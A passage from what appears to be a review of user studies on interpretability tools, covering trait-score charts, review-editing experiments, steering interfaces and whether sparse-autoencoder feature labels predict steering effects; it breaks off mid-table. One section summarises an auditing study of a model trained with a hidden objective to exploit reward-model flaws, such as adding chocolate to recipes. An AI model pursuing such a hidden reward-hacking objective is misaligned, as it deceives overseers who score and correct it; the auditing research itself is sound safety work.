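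However, the updating display drew those five scores as a row of dots, so someone could estimate their average by eye without reading the conversation or knowing anything about chatbots. The task does require integration, but participants may only be integrating points on a chart. Researchers could test this by showing the finished chart to people who never saw the conversation. If those people matched the average score as well as the participants did, then neither the conversation nor any understanding of the model would have improved the participants' estimates.

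The small gain shows that most participants did not copy the chart, even when they could have. Copying the starting scores would have cut the error before chatting from about 0.6 to almost nothing, but it fell by only about 0.08. The average error would also fall by that much if one person in seven copied the chart exactly and the others ignored it.

The updating chart also showed the final scores, including which of the two opposite traits was active, so anyone who copied them would have been right about every trait's direction. Yet the three groups did not differ significantly in how well they identified the direction (p = .67), and the updating chart was no better than the static one at bringing ratings close to the final scores. If the charts had taught people which traits their chatbot had, those people should have become better at telling whether it was, for example, empathetic or unempathetic.

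### Learning how large the scores usually are

A simpler explanation is that the charts taught people to give less extreme ratings. A score of 1 or −1 requires an activation as extreme as any in the calibration, so most scores are probably much closer to zero. People without a chart can't know this, but a glance at a sunburst with mostly short wedges would be enough to make someone choose 4 instead of 8.

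The table shows the effect for a hypothetical participant who rates six traits, A to F. In the third row, the participant has learned only to halve every rating.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | Error | Directions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait score | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 | | |
| Original rating | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.62 | 3 of 6 |
| Halved rating | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.32 | 3 of 6 |
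| Zero for every trait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 | Not counted |

Halving the ratings cuts the error by about half, but the participant still gets the direction of three traits wrong. Rating every trait zero lowers the error further. The error also fell in the real results, though by less. Karny and colleagues accurately report that the charts improved the magnitude of people's ratings but not their ability to identify a trait's direction.

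This explanation also covers the static chart, which showed how large the scores tended to be but not how the chatbot changed during the conversation. The updating chart showed many more examples, which could be why it helped more.

Researchers could test the idea by telling the control group the range in which most scores fall. They could also correlate each participant's ratings with the scores across traits, since halving every rating leaves the correlation unchanged. If participants with charts still predicted the scores better, they would have learned something about the individual traits.

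### Was participant P224 wrong?

One participant in the later study, P224, asked the chatbot practical questions and got kind-sounding replies. P224 rated the chatbot as empathetic, but its empathy score was negative, so the study counted the rating as wrong. Whether that is fair depends on what the negative score meant.

A model's activations can contain correct information that its answers do not. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model that was asked whether the conclusions of logical arguments were valid. It answered "yes" every time, so it was right exactly half the time. But a simple classifier that read the model's activations separated valid conclusions from invalid ones almost perfectly (AUC 0.96).

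In that experiment, the rules of logic determined whether a conclusion was valid. The researchers had no comparable independent standard for whether P224's chatbot was empathetic, so if a person and a score disagreed, either could be wrong.

A kind tone can be misleading. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) steered Qwen 2.5-7B along a direction for forgiveness and had it play games involving money. In a game about trusting a partner who had previously betrayed it, stronger steering made the model's language sound more forgiving to an AI judge, but the model also sent its partner less money, which was less forgiving. If P224 judged only by warm phrases, they could have been misled in a similar way, for example if the chatbot expressed sympathy and then ignored a worry they had mentioned.

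The same paper also gives a reason to doubt the score. Sun and Zhang measured the model's activations along a direction for altruism and got similar negative values whether or not they had told the model to be selfish. They suggest that the model may be self-interested by default, or that altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one direction. If the second explanation is right, a negative score shows that altruism is absent, not that the model is selfish. P224's chatbot may likewise have had a negative score because it was acting like an ordinary assistant. The problem with the zero point could also explain the score, since a chatbot halfway between compassionate and detached can get a negative one.

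P224's choice of topic may have mattered as well, since a person who asks only practical questions gives a chatbot few occasions to show empathy. *White-Box Monitoring for Personality Mirroring in Conversational AI* analysed 2,940 simulated conversations with Google's Gemma-2-27B-it. When the simulated users had no particular personality, the topic accounted for 53% to 64% of the variation in the model's trait readings. The readings broadly agreed with an AI judge and with measurements of the text, so they reflected real differences in how the model wrote. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) found that in three open models, including Gemma 2 27B, coding and how-to questions kept the models in their usual assistant persona, while emotional disclosures drew them away from it.

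The user's message can have a large effect on the score. When Karny and colleagues simulated messages that would draw out empathy, a single message raised the assistant's empathy score by 0.66 on average, while messages that would draw out the opposite lowered it by only 0.12. During the experiment, the software recalculated the scores after each user message, using the conversation so far.

The point in the text where researchers read the activations also matters. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) distinguishes between activations at the last token of a prompt, which reflect the context before the model replies, and activations averaged over the reply, which reflect what the model expressed. P224 was rating the answers, and a chatbot could write a warm answer even after a dry question had lowered the first kind of reading.

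These findings make it quite possible that P224 was right about the behaviour and that the score accurately measured something else. Asking other people to read the conversation would settle this. Human judgements of this kind can be reliable. In *FATE-5* (2026), people read 50 dialogues between two AI agents, generated with Llama-3-8B, and judged which agent showed more of a given personality trait. The raters agreed closely, with a split-half reliability of 0.90. The MIT researchers could have asked a similar panel to rate their conversations, then checked both the participants' answers and the trait scores against the panel's ratings.

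### Predictions after the chart is gone

Neither MIT study removed the display to test what people had learned from it. The later study covers only the easiest of the three test conditions described earlier, the one in which people can see the display. Its second session used a system prompt that participants had not seen before, but the chart groups could see the scores for that prompt.

A third session could fill this gap. Everyone would read a new system prompt without a chart and predict how the chatbot would behave. Independent readers would rate its replies. The second session would also need a placebo group, whose charts showed scores from a different chatbot. People in that group would get used to the display and learn how large scores usually are, but they would learn nothing true from the charts about the chatbot they were talking to. If the people who had used genuine charts predicted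 better in the third session than the placebo group, they would have learned something about the model that carried over to a new prompt.

Such a study would need many more participants, because an effect that remains after the chart is removed will probably be smaller than the effects found with the chart in view. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, researchers would need about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² ≈ 392 people in each group, nearly five times as many as in the MIT study.

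## Experiments in which people change the model or its input

Some interfaces let people change a model or its input and see the effect. This should be a better way to learn about causes than highlights, written explanations or charts, which leave people to work out what a change would do. Few experiments have tested this, and the most informative one is about fake hotel reviews.

### Editing hotel reviews

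Arora and colleagues recruited 173 people on Mechanical Turk for sessions of about 90 minutes, with 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews of hotels. Participants guessed a classifier's prediction for each review before seeing it, then edited the text to try to lower the classifier's confidence in that prediction and, if possible, reverse it. They earned $20, plus 10 cents for each correct guess and 20 cents for each reversal. Edits had to preserve the guest's experience of the hotel, so participants could change "My husband and I" to "We" but could not change friendly staff to unfriendly staff.

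The study used two classifiers. One was the linear model described earlier, and the other was built on BERT. Both identified fake reviews with almost 90% accuracy. For the linear model, the tool group saw the word weights as highlights. BERT has no such weights, so the researchers tried four kinds of explanation for it:

- LIME highlights;
- integrated gradients, which score a word by adding up how sensitive the output is to it as the input changes step by step from a neutral starting point to the real review;
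- highlights from a linear imitation of BERT;
- the same highlights plus a list of 40 words, 20 for each verdict, to which the imitation gave the largest weights.

The researchers built the imitation by training a linear model to reproduce BERT's classifications of about 13,700 TripAdvisor hotel reviews. The two models' classifications matched on 88.2% of those reviews.

All explanations disappeared for the test reviews. The table shows the results, with falls in confidence in percentage points.

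| Classifier and explanation | Verdicts guessed correctly | Fall in confidence, training | Fall in confidence, test | Verdicts reversed, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, none | 53.1% | 8.0 | 5.9 | 15.0% |
| Linear, word weights | 54.5% | 21.3 | 8.9 | 16.0% |
| BERT, none | 57.1% | 10.7 | 9.2 | 12.4% |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 10.2 | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 16.5 | 10.4 | 13.6% |
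| BERT, imitation's weights | 60.5% | 22.6 | 14.9 | 21.3% |
| BERT, imitation's weights and word list | 55.7% | 29.9 | 23.6 | 31.6% |

None of the explanations clearly helped people guess the verdicts. The largest gain over the control group was 3.4 points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to +8.8), for the imitation's weights.

The control groups edited reviews too, so the study cannot show whether editing teaches more than reading explanations. People who edited without explanations learned very little. Even with dozens of experiments each, they guessed only slightly better than a coin toss on average. The averages include guesses from the start of the session, before anyone had learned anything, so accuracy by the end may have been somewhat higher.

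When people tried to lower the linear model's confidence, however, those who had seen its word weights did about 3 points better in the test than the control group. Arora and colleagues call this statistically significant at the 5% level, but the interval they report runs from −0.2 to +6.0, so the result is borderline.

The linear imitation with its word list helped most clearly. In the test, people who had studied it lowered BERT's confidence by 14.3 points more than the control group did (interval 8.7 to 19.9) and reversed its verdict 18.7 percentage points more often. The imitation's highlights without the list gave a smaller gain of 5.0 points, which could be due to chance. Integrated gradients helped only while they were on screen, and LIME did not help even then.

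People learned more from an imitation of BERT than from methods that probe BERT itself. One likely reason is that the imitation gives each word the same weight in every review, so what people learn from one review applies to others. LIME calculates new weights for each review, so a word that matters in one may not matter in the next. The word list was also short enough for people to remember at least part of it. During the test, when they could no longer see the list, about 18% of their insertions contained words from it.

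LIME failed even though participants used its highlights. With LIME, 67% of their first substitutions fell on the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words, compared with about 20% expected from random editing. This was a higher share than with any other method. But editing the words LIME highlighted contributed less to lowering BERT's confidence than editing the words highlighted by integrated gradients or the imitation.

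### Moving a model without being able to simulate it

The people with the word list could push BERT's verdicts around, yet they were no better than anyone else at guessing them. The arithmetic of a linear model shows how this can happen. Such a model calculates a score *s* by adding up the weights of all the words in a review, and turns it into a probability that the review is fake:

*P*(fake) = 1 / (1 + e^−*s*)

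Suppose a participant has learned that "family" adds 0.6 to the score and "floor" subtracts 0.4 (invented weights). A review contains both words and a hundred others whose weights the participant does not know. The table shows two possibilities for those other words.

| | Other words add 1.1 | Other words subtract 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.3 | −0.9 |
| Probability of "fake" | 79% | 29% |
| Verdict | Fake | Genuine |
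| Probability of "fake" without "family" | 67% | 18% |

The participant cannot guess the verdict, because it depends mostly on words they know nothing about. But deleting "family" lowers the probability of "fake" by 11 or 12 points in both cases. A participant who knows the effect of that one word can therefore change the probability without knowing the whole sum, which they would need to predict the verdict. Arora and colleagues similarly argue that people doing the editing task may learn a few associations they can use without understanding how everything combines.

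The effect of a word in BERT can depend on its context, so adding up word weights only approximates what BERT does. The imitation's high rate of agreement suggests that the approximation is close for hotel reviews, but it might be much worse for a chatbot that writes code or gives medical advice.

The scoring also favours the editing task. That task measures how far the model's confidence falls, so it is more likely to detect a small amount of knowledge than a task that marks each guess right or wrong.

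Someone who knows that a certain word makes "fake" less likely has a small causal model that can predict the effect of an edit. The experiment did not test such predictions. Participants learned the verdict before they started editing, so they knew which way to change it and could proceed by trial and error. The control group could do the same, so trial and error cannot explain the difference between the groups, but the word list may have helped mainly by giving people better edits to try. Asking participants which of two edits would lower the confidence more, with the feedback switched off, would show whether the list also helped them predict an edit's effect.

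### Predicting what happens when part of an image is covered

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) ran almost exactly that test on single units inside InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. A popular way to explain a unit is to generate an artificial image that activates it as strongly as possible. Supporters argue that such an image isolates what causes the activation. Real photographs also contain things that merely accompany the cause. For example, a unit that responds to dogs' eyes will also be active for photographs of dogs' faces.

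Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square patch covering a different part, and chose the copy that would activate the unit more. Someone who knows that the unit responds to eyes should choose the copy in which the eyes are still visible. Each person answered 18 such questions without feedback. The researchers assigned 50 online participants to each of five groups, four of which had nine reference images to guide them:

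| Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Artificial images | 67% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs, or a mix of photographs and artificial images | 66% to 67% |

The artificial images therefore raised people's accuracy by about 7 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 5. (The paper's abstract reports 68% accuracy with these images.) But people predicted the effect of an intervention just as well from ordinary photographs that activated the unit strongly, even though the artificial images were supposed to isolate causes.

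People scored 60% with no information about the unit, since they can guess that covering the main object will matter more than covering a patch of sky. Zimmermann and colleagues tried two such rules, keeping the main object visible and covering the plainer area, and each scored about 63%. People who saw the reference images scored only about 4 points higher than that.

For each photograph, the researchers chose the two patch positions with the largest and smallest effects on the unit, which made the questions easier than a random sample would have been. Two of the researchers took the test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants, so lack of effort or expertise does not explain the modest results. Accuracy tended to be higher when the two patches differed more in their effects, and it varied a lot from unit to unit.

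This is a sound test of whether people can predict the effect of an intervention, since it has a baseline and participants could not run the edit. But participants were tested only while the display was visible, and they never intervened themselves.

### Choosing one's own tests

To test whether intervening teaches people something, an experiment has to compare people who choose the interventions with others who see the same results. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, using an imaginary machine that lights up when the right objects are on it. In their study, 306 adults tried to work out which of four objects were "nexioms", the ones that operate the machine. Any one nexiom was enough for half of the participants' machines, while the rest needed all of their nexioms at once.

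The researchers divided the participants equally among three roles. Explorers chose which objects to test and saw what happened. Each observer watched one explorer's tests and results. Proposers suggested their own tests but saw the results of an explorer's tests instead.

The table shows the share of people who were right when the machine needed all of its nexioms together.

| Role | Identified exactly the right objects | Identified the rule |
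|---|---|---|
| Explorer | 69% | 82% |
| Observer | 45% | 69% |
| Proposer | 12% | 57% |

Explorers and observers had the same evidence, so the difference between them must come from choosing the tests. Choosing probably helped because explorers could test the idea they had in mind, while observers had to guess why someone else was trying a particular combination. Proposers also planned tests but did not see the results of the ones they suggested. Samiei and colleagues conclude that people benefit from seeing the results of their own choices, and that planning tests is not enough. Proposers may also have been confused by suggesting one test and seeing the result of another.

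Samiei and colleagues report the averages for the three roles without significance tests. If the groups of 51 people are treated as independent, the 24-point gap between explorers and observers in identifying the objects has a 95% interval of about 5 to 43 points. The interval for their 13-point gap in identifying the rule is about −4 to +30 points, so only the gap in identifying the objects is clearly above zero.

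Causes that work only in combination are also common in language models. Gemma makes its `randomNum` mistake only when the formula is unusual and the names suggest a range. With a conventional formula, an answer based on the names would be about right. Explorers ran an average of 9.6 tests when the machine needed several objects together and 6.4 when one was enough, which suggests that people will need more edits to find a combined cause like the one behind Gemma's mistake.

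But a machine with four objects is far simpler than a language model. Four objects and two rules allow 2⁴ × 2 = 32 possible explanations, and a person can rule most of them out in ten minutes. Nobody can list the possible explanations for a chatbot's answer. The participants also had to name the causes, not predict what the machine would do with a new combination of objects.

### More control, same understanding

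The Karlsruhe study by Kölmel and colleagues asked people for predictions and found no benefit from giving them more control. In the study, 64 students spent 30 minutes studying a classifier that predicted a yes/no outcome from five numbers, labelled A to E. Only A, B and C affected the outcome. The labels had no meaning, so the students couldn't rely on what they knew about the world.

Participants chose from ten data points and asked for counterfactual explanations. Each explanation was a set of ten slightly altered versions of the data point that would reverse the model's output. Participants could ask for as many sets as they liked. One group always got explanations made with the same settings. For the second group, the software varied the settings at random, for example by keeping one of the numbers fixed. The third group controlled the settings with sliders.

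All participants then said which numbers affected the outcome, predicted the classifier's decisions on new data points, and picked the change most likely to reverse a decision.

| Group | Understanding, out of 10 | Self-rated understanding, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed settings | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| Random settings | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| Sliders | 7.4 | 3.1 |

Both groups had access to the same information, but the people with sliders selected data points and generated explanations about twice as often as those with fixed settings. They saw more of the information and still did no better. The reported averages and spreads give a 95% interval of about −1.2 to +0.6 points for the difference between these two groups, so a large benefit from the sliders is unlikely, though a small one is possible. Scores were high in every group, which left little room for improvement. Every group also had explanations,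 so the study cannot show how much people learned from them.

The group with the least control felt it understood the classifier best, and the group with sliders reported more frustration and mental effort. As with self-explanations, people's sense of their own understanding was a poor guide to their performance.

These findings are compatible with those of Samiei and colleagues, whose explorers decided exactly what to test. The Karlsruhe sliders only influenced how a program generated examples, and no group could enter its own data point. The benefit of intervening may depend on being able to ask a specific question and get it answered, and a tool can have many controls without allowing this.

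### Tools for language models

Several teams have built tools that let people intervene on modern language models, and have tested these tools with users. The teams mostly studied whether users liked the tools or noticed their effects.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built TalkTuner, a dashboard that reads the user's apparent age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a Llama 2 chatbot's activations. Users can also set these attributes to steer the model. When the researchers set socioeconomic status to "low" and asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot claimed there were no direct flights, although it had offered some before.

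In the user study, 19 people asked the chatbot for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. One participant set his status to "low" and saw his ten-day Maldives itinerary shrink to eight days. The dashboard also wrongly listed him as female, which explained why the chatbot had been suggesting dresses. Someone who saw the dashboard before reading the answer might have predicted the dresses, but the researchers didn't measure prediction. Their measures included trust, enjoyment and how often the inferred attributes were correct. Trust tended to rise when the chatbot's inferences about the user were accurate and fall when people discovered stereotyped answers.

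LLM Analyzer removes or replaces meaningful phrases in the prompt, runs the model on each version, and groups the results in a table. *Understanding Large Language Model Behaviors through Interactive Counterfactual Generation and Analysis* (Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates it on a question about a woman who is 22 weeks pregnant and has a urinary infection. The model recommended the antibiotic nitrofurantoin, which is suitable at that stage but not near the end of pregnancy. When the tool changed "22 weeks" to "38 weeks", the model usually, but not always, switched to another treatment.

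Eight people then used the tool for 20 minutes to explain one answer from GPT-3.5. They rated its usefulness at 4.6 out of 5 for exploring "what if" questions, 3.8 for explaining why the model gave its answer, and 3.6 for explaining what would keep the answer the same. The tool answers a "what if" question by running the model on the edited input, so a high rating does not show that anyone could have predicted the result.

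*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) helps people search for features in a model's sparse autoencoders and use them to steer the model. In one demonstration, a feature labelled as being about plants also activated on "plant" meaning a factory. Twelve computer science students used the tool to find the feature most relevant to negative emotions, then explored a concept of their choice. They rated the steering view 4.6 out of 5 for letting them observe a feature's causal effect. The study did not test whether they could predict those effects from the features' labels.

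In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, by far the largest of these studies, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) tested whether readers notice steering. They steered a version of Llama 3 towards six emotions at up to eight strengths, and 190 people gave over 7,000 ratings of how emotional and how comprehensible the resulting texts were. Moderate steering made the target emotion stronger while keeping the text comprehensible. The effect was largest for disgust and fear and very small for surprise.

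Someone who expected the same setting to work equally well for every emotion would therefore have been wrong about surprise. A good test of prediction would be to show people the effects of steering on disgust and fear, then ask how much the same strength will change a text steered towards surprise. The participants were not asked this question, and they did not operate the controls.

### Repairing a mistake without finding its cause

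*From Attribution to Action* looks most closely at how people reason while steering a model. Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight machine learning researchers and engineers who were trying to correct mistakes made by CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In one task, words written on an image misled CLIP, for instance making it mistake a banana for a zebra. In the other, swapping a man for a woman in a picture made CLIP predict a lower-status job.

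Participants first saw which internal components had contributed most to the mistake. They then got a slider for each component, which changed the component's activation from *a* to *a*(1 + *m*). Setting *m* to −1 switched the component off, and setting *m* to 1 doubled its activation.

All eight people corrected both kinds of mistake. Before using the sliders, they could only point out components that seemed connected with the error. Six later stated a causal hypothesis before testing it. One predicted that weakening a concept would make the answer "jump to CEO", and it did. This was a forecast of an intervention's effect, but the researchers did not collect such forecasts systematically or count how many came true.

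Another participant fixed the banana type of mistake after four attempts without recognising the problem or finding the component responsible. Only one of the eight participants correctly understood what the slider did to the activation, while four thought it adjusted the model's weights. So a successful repair is weak evidence of understanding, much as in the hotel review experiment. The tasks were also easy, as Labarta and colleagues acknowledge, because the misleading text and the change of gender were obvious in the images.

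Some participants recognized these limits. Three worried that changing one component would have unwanted effects on others, and three pointed out that correcting a single image does not show that the same change will work elsewhere. A held-out test would address the second concern.

The table brings together the studies of editing, steering and active exploration.

| Study | People | What the researchers measured | Predictions on held-out cases |
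|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | 173 | Guesses of verdicts; falls in confidence | Yes |
| Zimmermann and colleagues | 50 per group | Choice of the patch with the smaller effect | Yes |
| Kölmel and colleagues | 64 | Causes, new verdicts and reversals; workload | Yes |
| Samiei and colleagues | 306 | Identification of causes and rules | None reported |
| Chen, Wu and colleagues | 19 | Attitudes, trust, accuracy of inferred attributes | None reported |
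| Cheng and colleagues | 8 | Usability, usefulness, ways of using the tool | None reported |
| *ConceptViz* | 12 | Ratings and interviews | None reported |
| Diallo and colleagues | 190 | Perceived emotion and comprehensibility | None reported |
| Labarta and colleagues | 8 | Repairs, reasoning, trust, perceived risks | None reported |

Only three of the nine tested people's predictions on held-out cases, and none of those three covered any of the four tools for chatbots and other text-writing models. A version of the TalkTuner study could test such predictions. People would use the controls for a while, then lose access to them and predict whether changing an attribute would alter the answers to new questions. A comparison group would make the same predictions after reading the same pairs of answers without the dashboard.

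### Searching for a hidden objective

Some of the best-known human successes with interpretability tools come from a different kind of task, looking for the cause of a model's behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams of researchers to find it.

The model had learned from invented documents about flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. According to one document, reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. The model's hidden objective was to exploit such flaws. The teams did not know the objective or how the model had acquired it.

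Three teams had access to the model's internal workings and training data, and all three succeeded. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to draw out unusual behaviour, and searches through the data. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model and read its replies, failed. Researchers have since given AI agents similar auditing tasks.

This is good evidence that skilled people with enough access can find a cause that the model's ordinary answers do not reveal. It is weaker evidence about interpretability tools, because the team that failed had neither the training data nor access to the model's internals. With only four teams, differences in skill or luck could also have affected the outcome.

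The exercise did not measure forecasting either. A team that has found the objective should be able to predict that the model will add chocolate to recipes where it does not belong. But a team could also identify the objective by finding the documents that describe it, and still misjudge when the model acts on it. A stricter test was possible, because the model also exploited some flaws that were described in its training documents but that it had not been trained to exploit. The researchers could have asked each team which of these flaws the model would exploit, and in which prompts, and compared the answers with those of people who had only been given a one-sentence description of the objective.

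## Whether labels on internal features foretell what changing them does

People who steer a model with a tool such as *ConceptViz* usually choose features by their labels. If a feature is labeled "coffee", they expect the model to write more about coffee when they amplify that feature. If it doesn't, even someone who read the display carefully will have a false belief about the feature's effect. Researchers can check labels without human participants by changing the features and measuring what the model does.

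### How a feature gets its label

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder works out how active each feature is from the model's activation *x*. The decoder then rebuilds *x* by adding up one fixed direction per feature:

*x* ≈ *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *z*₁ is how active feature 1 is, *d*₁ is its direction, and *b* is a constant. Training rewards close reconstruction, regardless of what the model goes on to write.

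A feature's label describes the text that makes the encoder activate it. To write the label, an AI model reads passages in which the feature is active, with the activating tokens marked. In the usual check, which *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) also uses, an AI judge uses the label to pick out which new passages activate the feature. A label that passes can therefore be used to predict when *z* will be above zero. Steering uses the direction *d*, and its effect depends on what the later layers do with *d*, which neither the labelling nor the check measures.

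Some labels don't even predict when a feature is active. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia labels as instructions for web development, but texts written to fit that label did not activate it. Another feature, labelled "third-person singular verbs", was active on the word "Hates" in film titles. These examples were chosen to show off the paper's own labelling method, so they don't indicate how common such errors are.

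Wrong labels also make predictions about steering less reliable. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, tried to make four models mention ten simple topics, such as yoga and snow. Steering with sparse autoencoder features required larger changes to the activations than some other methods did, and the researchers mainly blame the labels. For example, a feature labelled "references to coffee" was sometimes about beans, including coffee beans, and amplifying it only sometimes produced more mentions of coffee.

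### Input features and output features

A label can also be right about when a feature is active but mislead people about what changing the feature does. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured activation and effect separately in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. For each feature, they took the top 20 tokens from the logit lens, a method that converts a direction inside the model into a list of tokens while skipping the remaining layers.

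The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that are also on this list. For the output score, the researchers amplified the feature while the model processed the neutral prompt "In my experience,". They took the listed token that ranked highest among the model's predictions and calculated:

*P* = (1 − *r*/*V*) × *p*

Here, *p* is the token's probability, *r* is its rank and *V* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The output score is *P* with the feature amplified minus *P* without amplification. A score near 1 means amplifying the feature makes the model almost certain to write a listed word next.

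One feature in layer 8 had "primary" and its variants at the top of its list. Its input score was 0.82, so a label such as "the word *primary*" would have been accurate, but its output score was 0.000005. With weak amplification, the model continued "She saw a" with a woman dressed in black, as it might have done without amplification. With strong amplification, it wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary", which "school" often follows.

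A feature in layer 22 showed the opposite pattern. Its list contained only forms of "hair", but none of the tokens that most activated it were on the list, so its input score was 0. Its output score was 0.81, and at a suitable steering strength the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Someone who labelled the feature from the passages that activate it could easily have missed this effect.

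Arad and colleagues gave input and output scores to 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2, for a total of 2,600 features in the 2B model and 4,200 in the 9B model. Few features scored high on both. High input scores were typical of the first half of the layers, and high output scores were typical of the last third.

The exceptions follow the same pattern as "primary". A feature for "contact" had an input score of 0.87 and an output score of 0.22, and amplifying it made the model write about "lenses". Amplifying a feature for "long" produced "term". Features with high input scores tended to produce words that often occur next to the words on their lists. A person could perhaps learn to expect that amplifying an early-layer feature will bring out the words that usually follow the labelled one.

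Discarding features with low output scores improved steering on AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods. In the researchers' own runs, filtering raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another, gains of 86% and 21%. The paper reports a two- to threefold gain, but it compares its results with scores the benchmark's creators had published. Simply prompting the model to discuss the concept scored about 1.07.

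An interface could show output scores beside its labels, since each score takes only one run of the model. But calculating a score requires carrying out the intervention, so the user sees a measured effect instead of inferring one from the label.

### Reading a label at more than one strength

A single steering test can also make a label look better than it is. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, point out that researchers usually check a label by steering one feature at one typical strength. They instead propose a grid of tests that covers the single feature, several features together, and a random direction, each at different strengths.

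Their main example is a feature labeled "AI self-disclaimer" in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba. The passages that activated it contained statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". The researchers asked the model eight questions about itself, such as whether it was sentient, and collected 96 answers at each strength.

| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
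|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

From the label, a reader would correctly expect suppressing the feature to reduce disclaimers, but would wrongly expect amplifying it to produce more of them, or at least no fewer. At +500, the model instead adopted the voice of a philosopher who is "deep in contemplation and introspection". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label names the conditions in which the feature is normally active, and that pushing the direction further has a different effect.

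The researchers report a weakness in the Qwen result. Only 12 of the 96 answers steered at +500 were free of repeated phrases and had a normal variety of words, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. The usual automatic checks for broken text flagged none of the 96 steered answers.

A similar feature in Gemma-2-2B gives cleaner evidence. When it was suppressed at a strength of −200, 89% of answers were free of the faults found in Qwen's. Disclaimers fell from 97% to 61% of answers, as the feature's label would suggest. But the share of answers written as "we" also rose from 6% to 100%, which the label did not suggest. In the answers that still had a disclaimer, the new voice appeared alongside it.

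Suppressing several features together can also have effects that their labels don't suggest. The researchers suppressed three Qwen features with labels about philosophy of mind, self-disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos. Suppressing any one of them at −500 left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. When they suppressed all three together, some recipes kept their layout but were filled with meaningless codes. This happened in 7 of 72 answers, compared with none of 360 when the researchers suppressed other sets of three features and 6 of 2,400 when they pushed the model equally far in random directions.

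Some labels matched the effect of changing their features. Amplifying a Llama-3.1-8B feature labelled as encyclopedic talk about AI capabilities brought related vocabulary into 50% to 80% of answers about recipes, engines and tyres, and most of the text stayed coherent.

The study doesn't establish how often labels fail. The researchers screened 50 Qwen features using a rule fixed in advance and found no further convincing cases, but when they changed features strongly enough to alter Qwen's style, its text was already breaking down. They also wrote the labels from their own collection of model answers, and a label based on a wider range of text might have covered the second voice.

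### The same feature in another prompt

Someone who has seen what a feature does in one prompt will naturally expect it to do the same in the next. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, using Gemma-2-2B and three types of sparse autoencoder. They removed a feature in up to 64 contexts, recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed each time, and checked whether these changes pointed in the same direction.

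The effect of changing a feature almost never had one consistent direction. Of 10,632 features that were connected with the country a city belongs to and had enough data to analyse, 25 had a consistent direction of effect, and about a fifth had effects that varied in a limited number of ways. Of 239 features that were active while the model carried out an operation on the prompt, such as copying a word or applying a made-up rule, only three had a consistent direction.

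Removing a copying feature should have different effects in different prompts, because the feature may help the model copy "apple" in one and "car" in another. A label such as "copies an earlier word" could be correct, but to predict the effect of removing the feature, a person would also need to work out which word the model was about to copy.

These features do affect the model's behaviour. Removing nine of them together reduced accuracy on one task from 100% to 18%, while removing nine similarly active features left it at about 94%. The consistency test is also strict because it covers the whole vocabulary. Two removals could both make "France" less likely and still count as different because of their effects on other words. So a rough prediction about one word may succeed more often than the figure of 25 suggests.

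In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) found features that predict wrong answers by Gemma 3 1B and 4B on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Changing these features shifted the models' preferences more than changing random active features did, but it rarely altered which answer the models chose. The direction of the effect was also unstable when the researchers reformatted the prompt or reordered the options. Labelling one of these features "about to make a mistake" might give users a fair warning, but turning the feature down would seldom correct the mistake.

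### Predicting side effects before steering

Other information about a feature might predict the effects of steering better than its label does. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict how cleanly a feature would steer the model, using statistics available beforehand. These included how close the feature's direction is to those of other features, how often it is active, which features are active with it, and how strongly its direction affects the output when the later layers are skipped.

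Duan steered 300 features in each of four models and measured the stability and collateral spread of the effects. Stability is how closely a feature's effects in different contexts line up with their average, and a score of 1 means they always lie along the same line. Collateral spread is the number of other features that the steering disturbs, divided by the size of its effect on the output. Duan then trained a simple statistical model on some of the features and used it to rank others. The table compares, in new contexts, the features it predicted would be clean with those it predicted would be messy.

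| Model | Stability, clean and messy | Collateral spread, clean and messy | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
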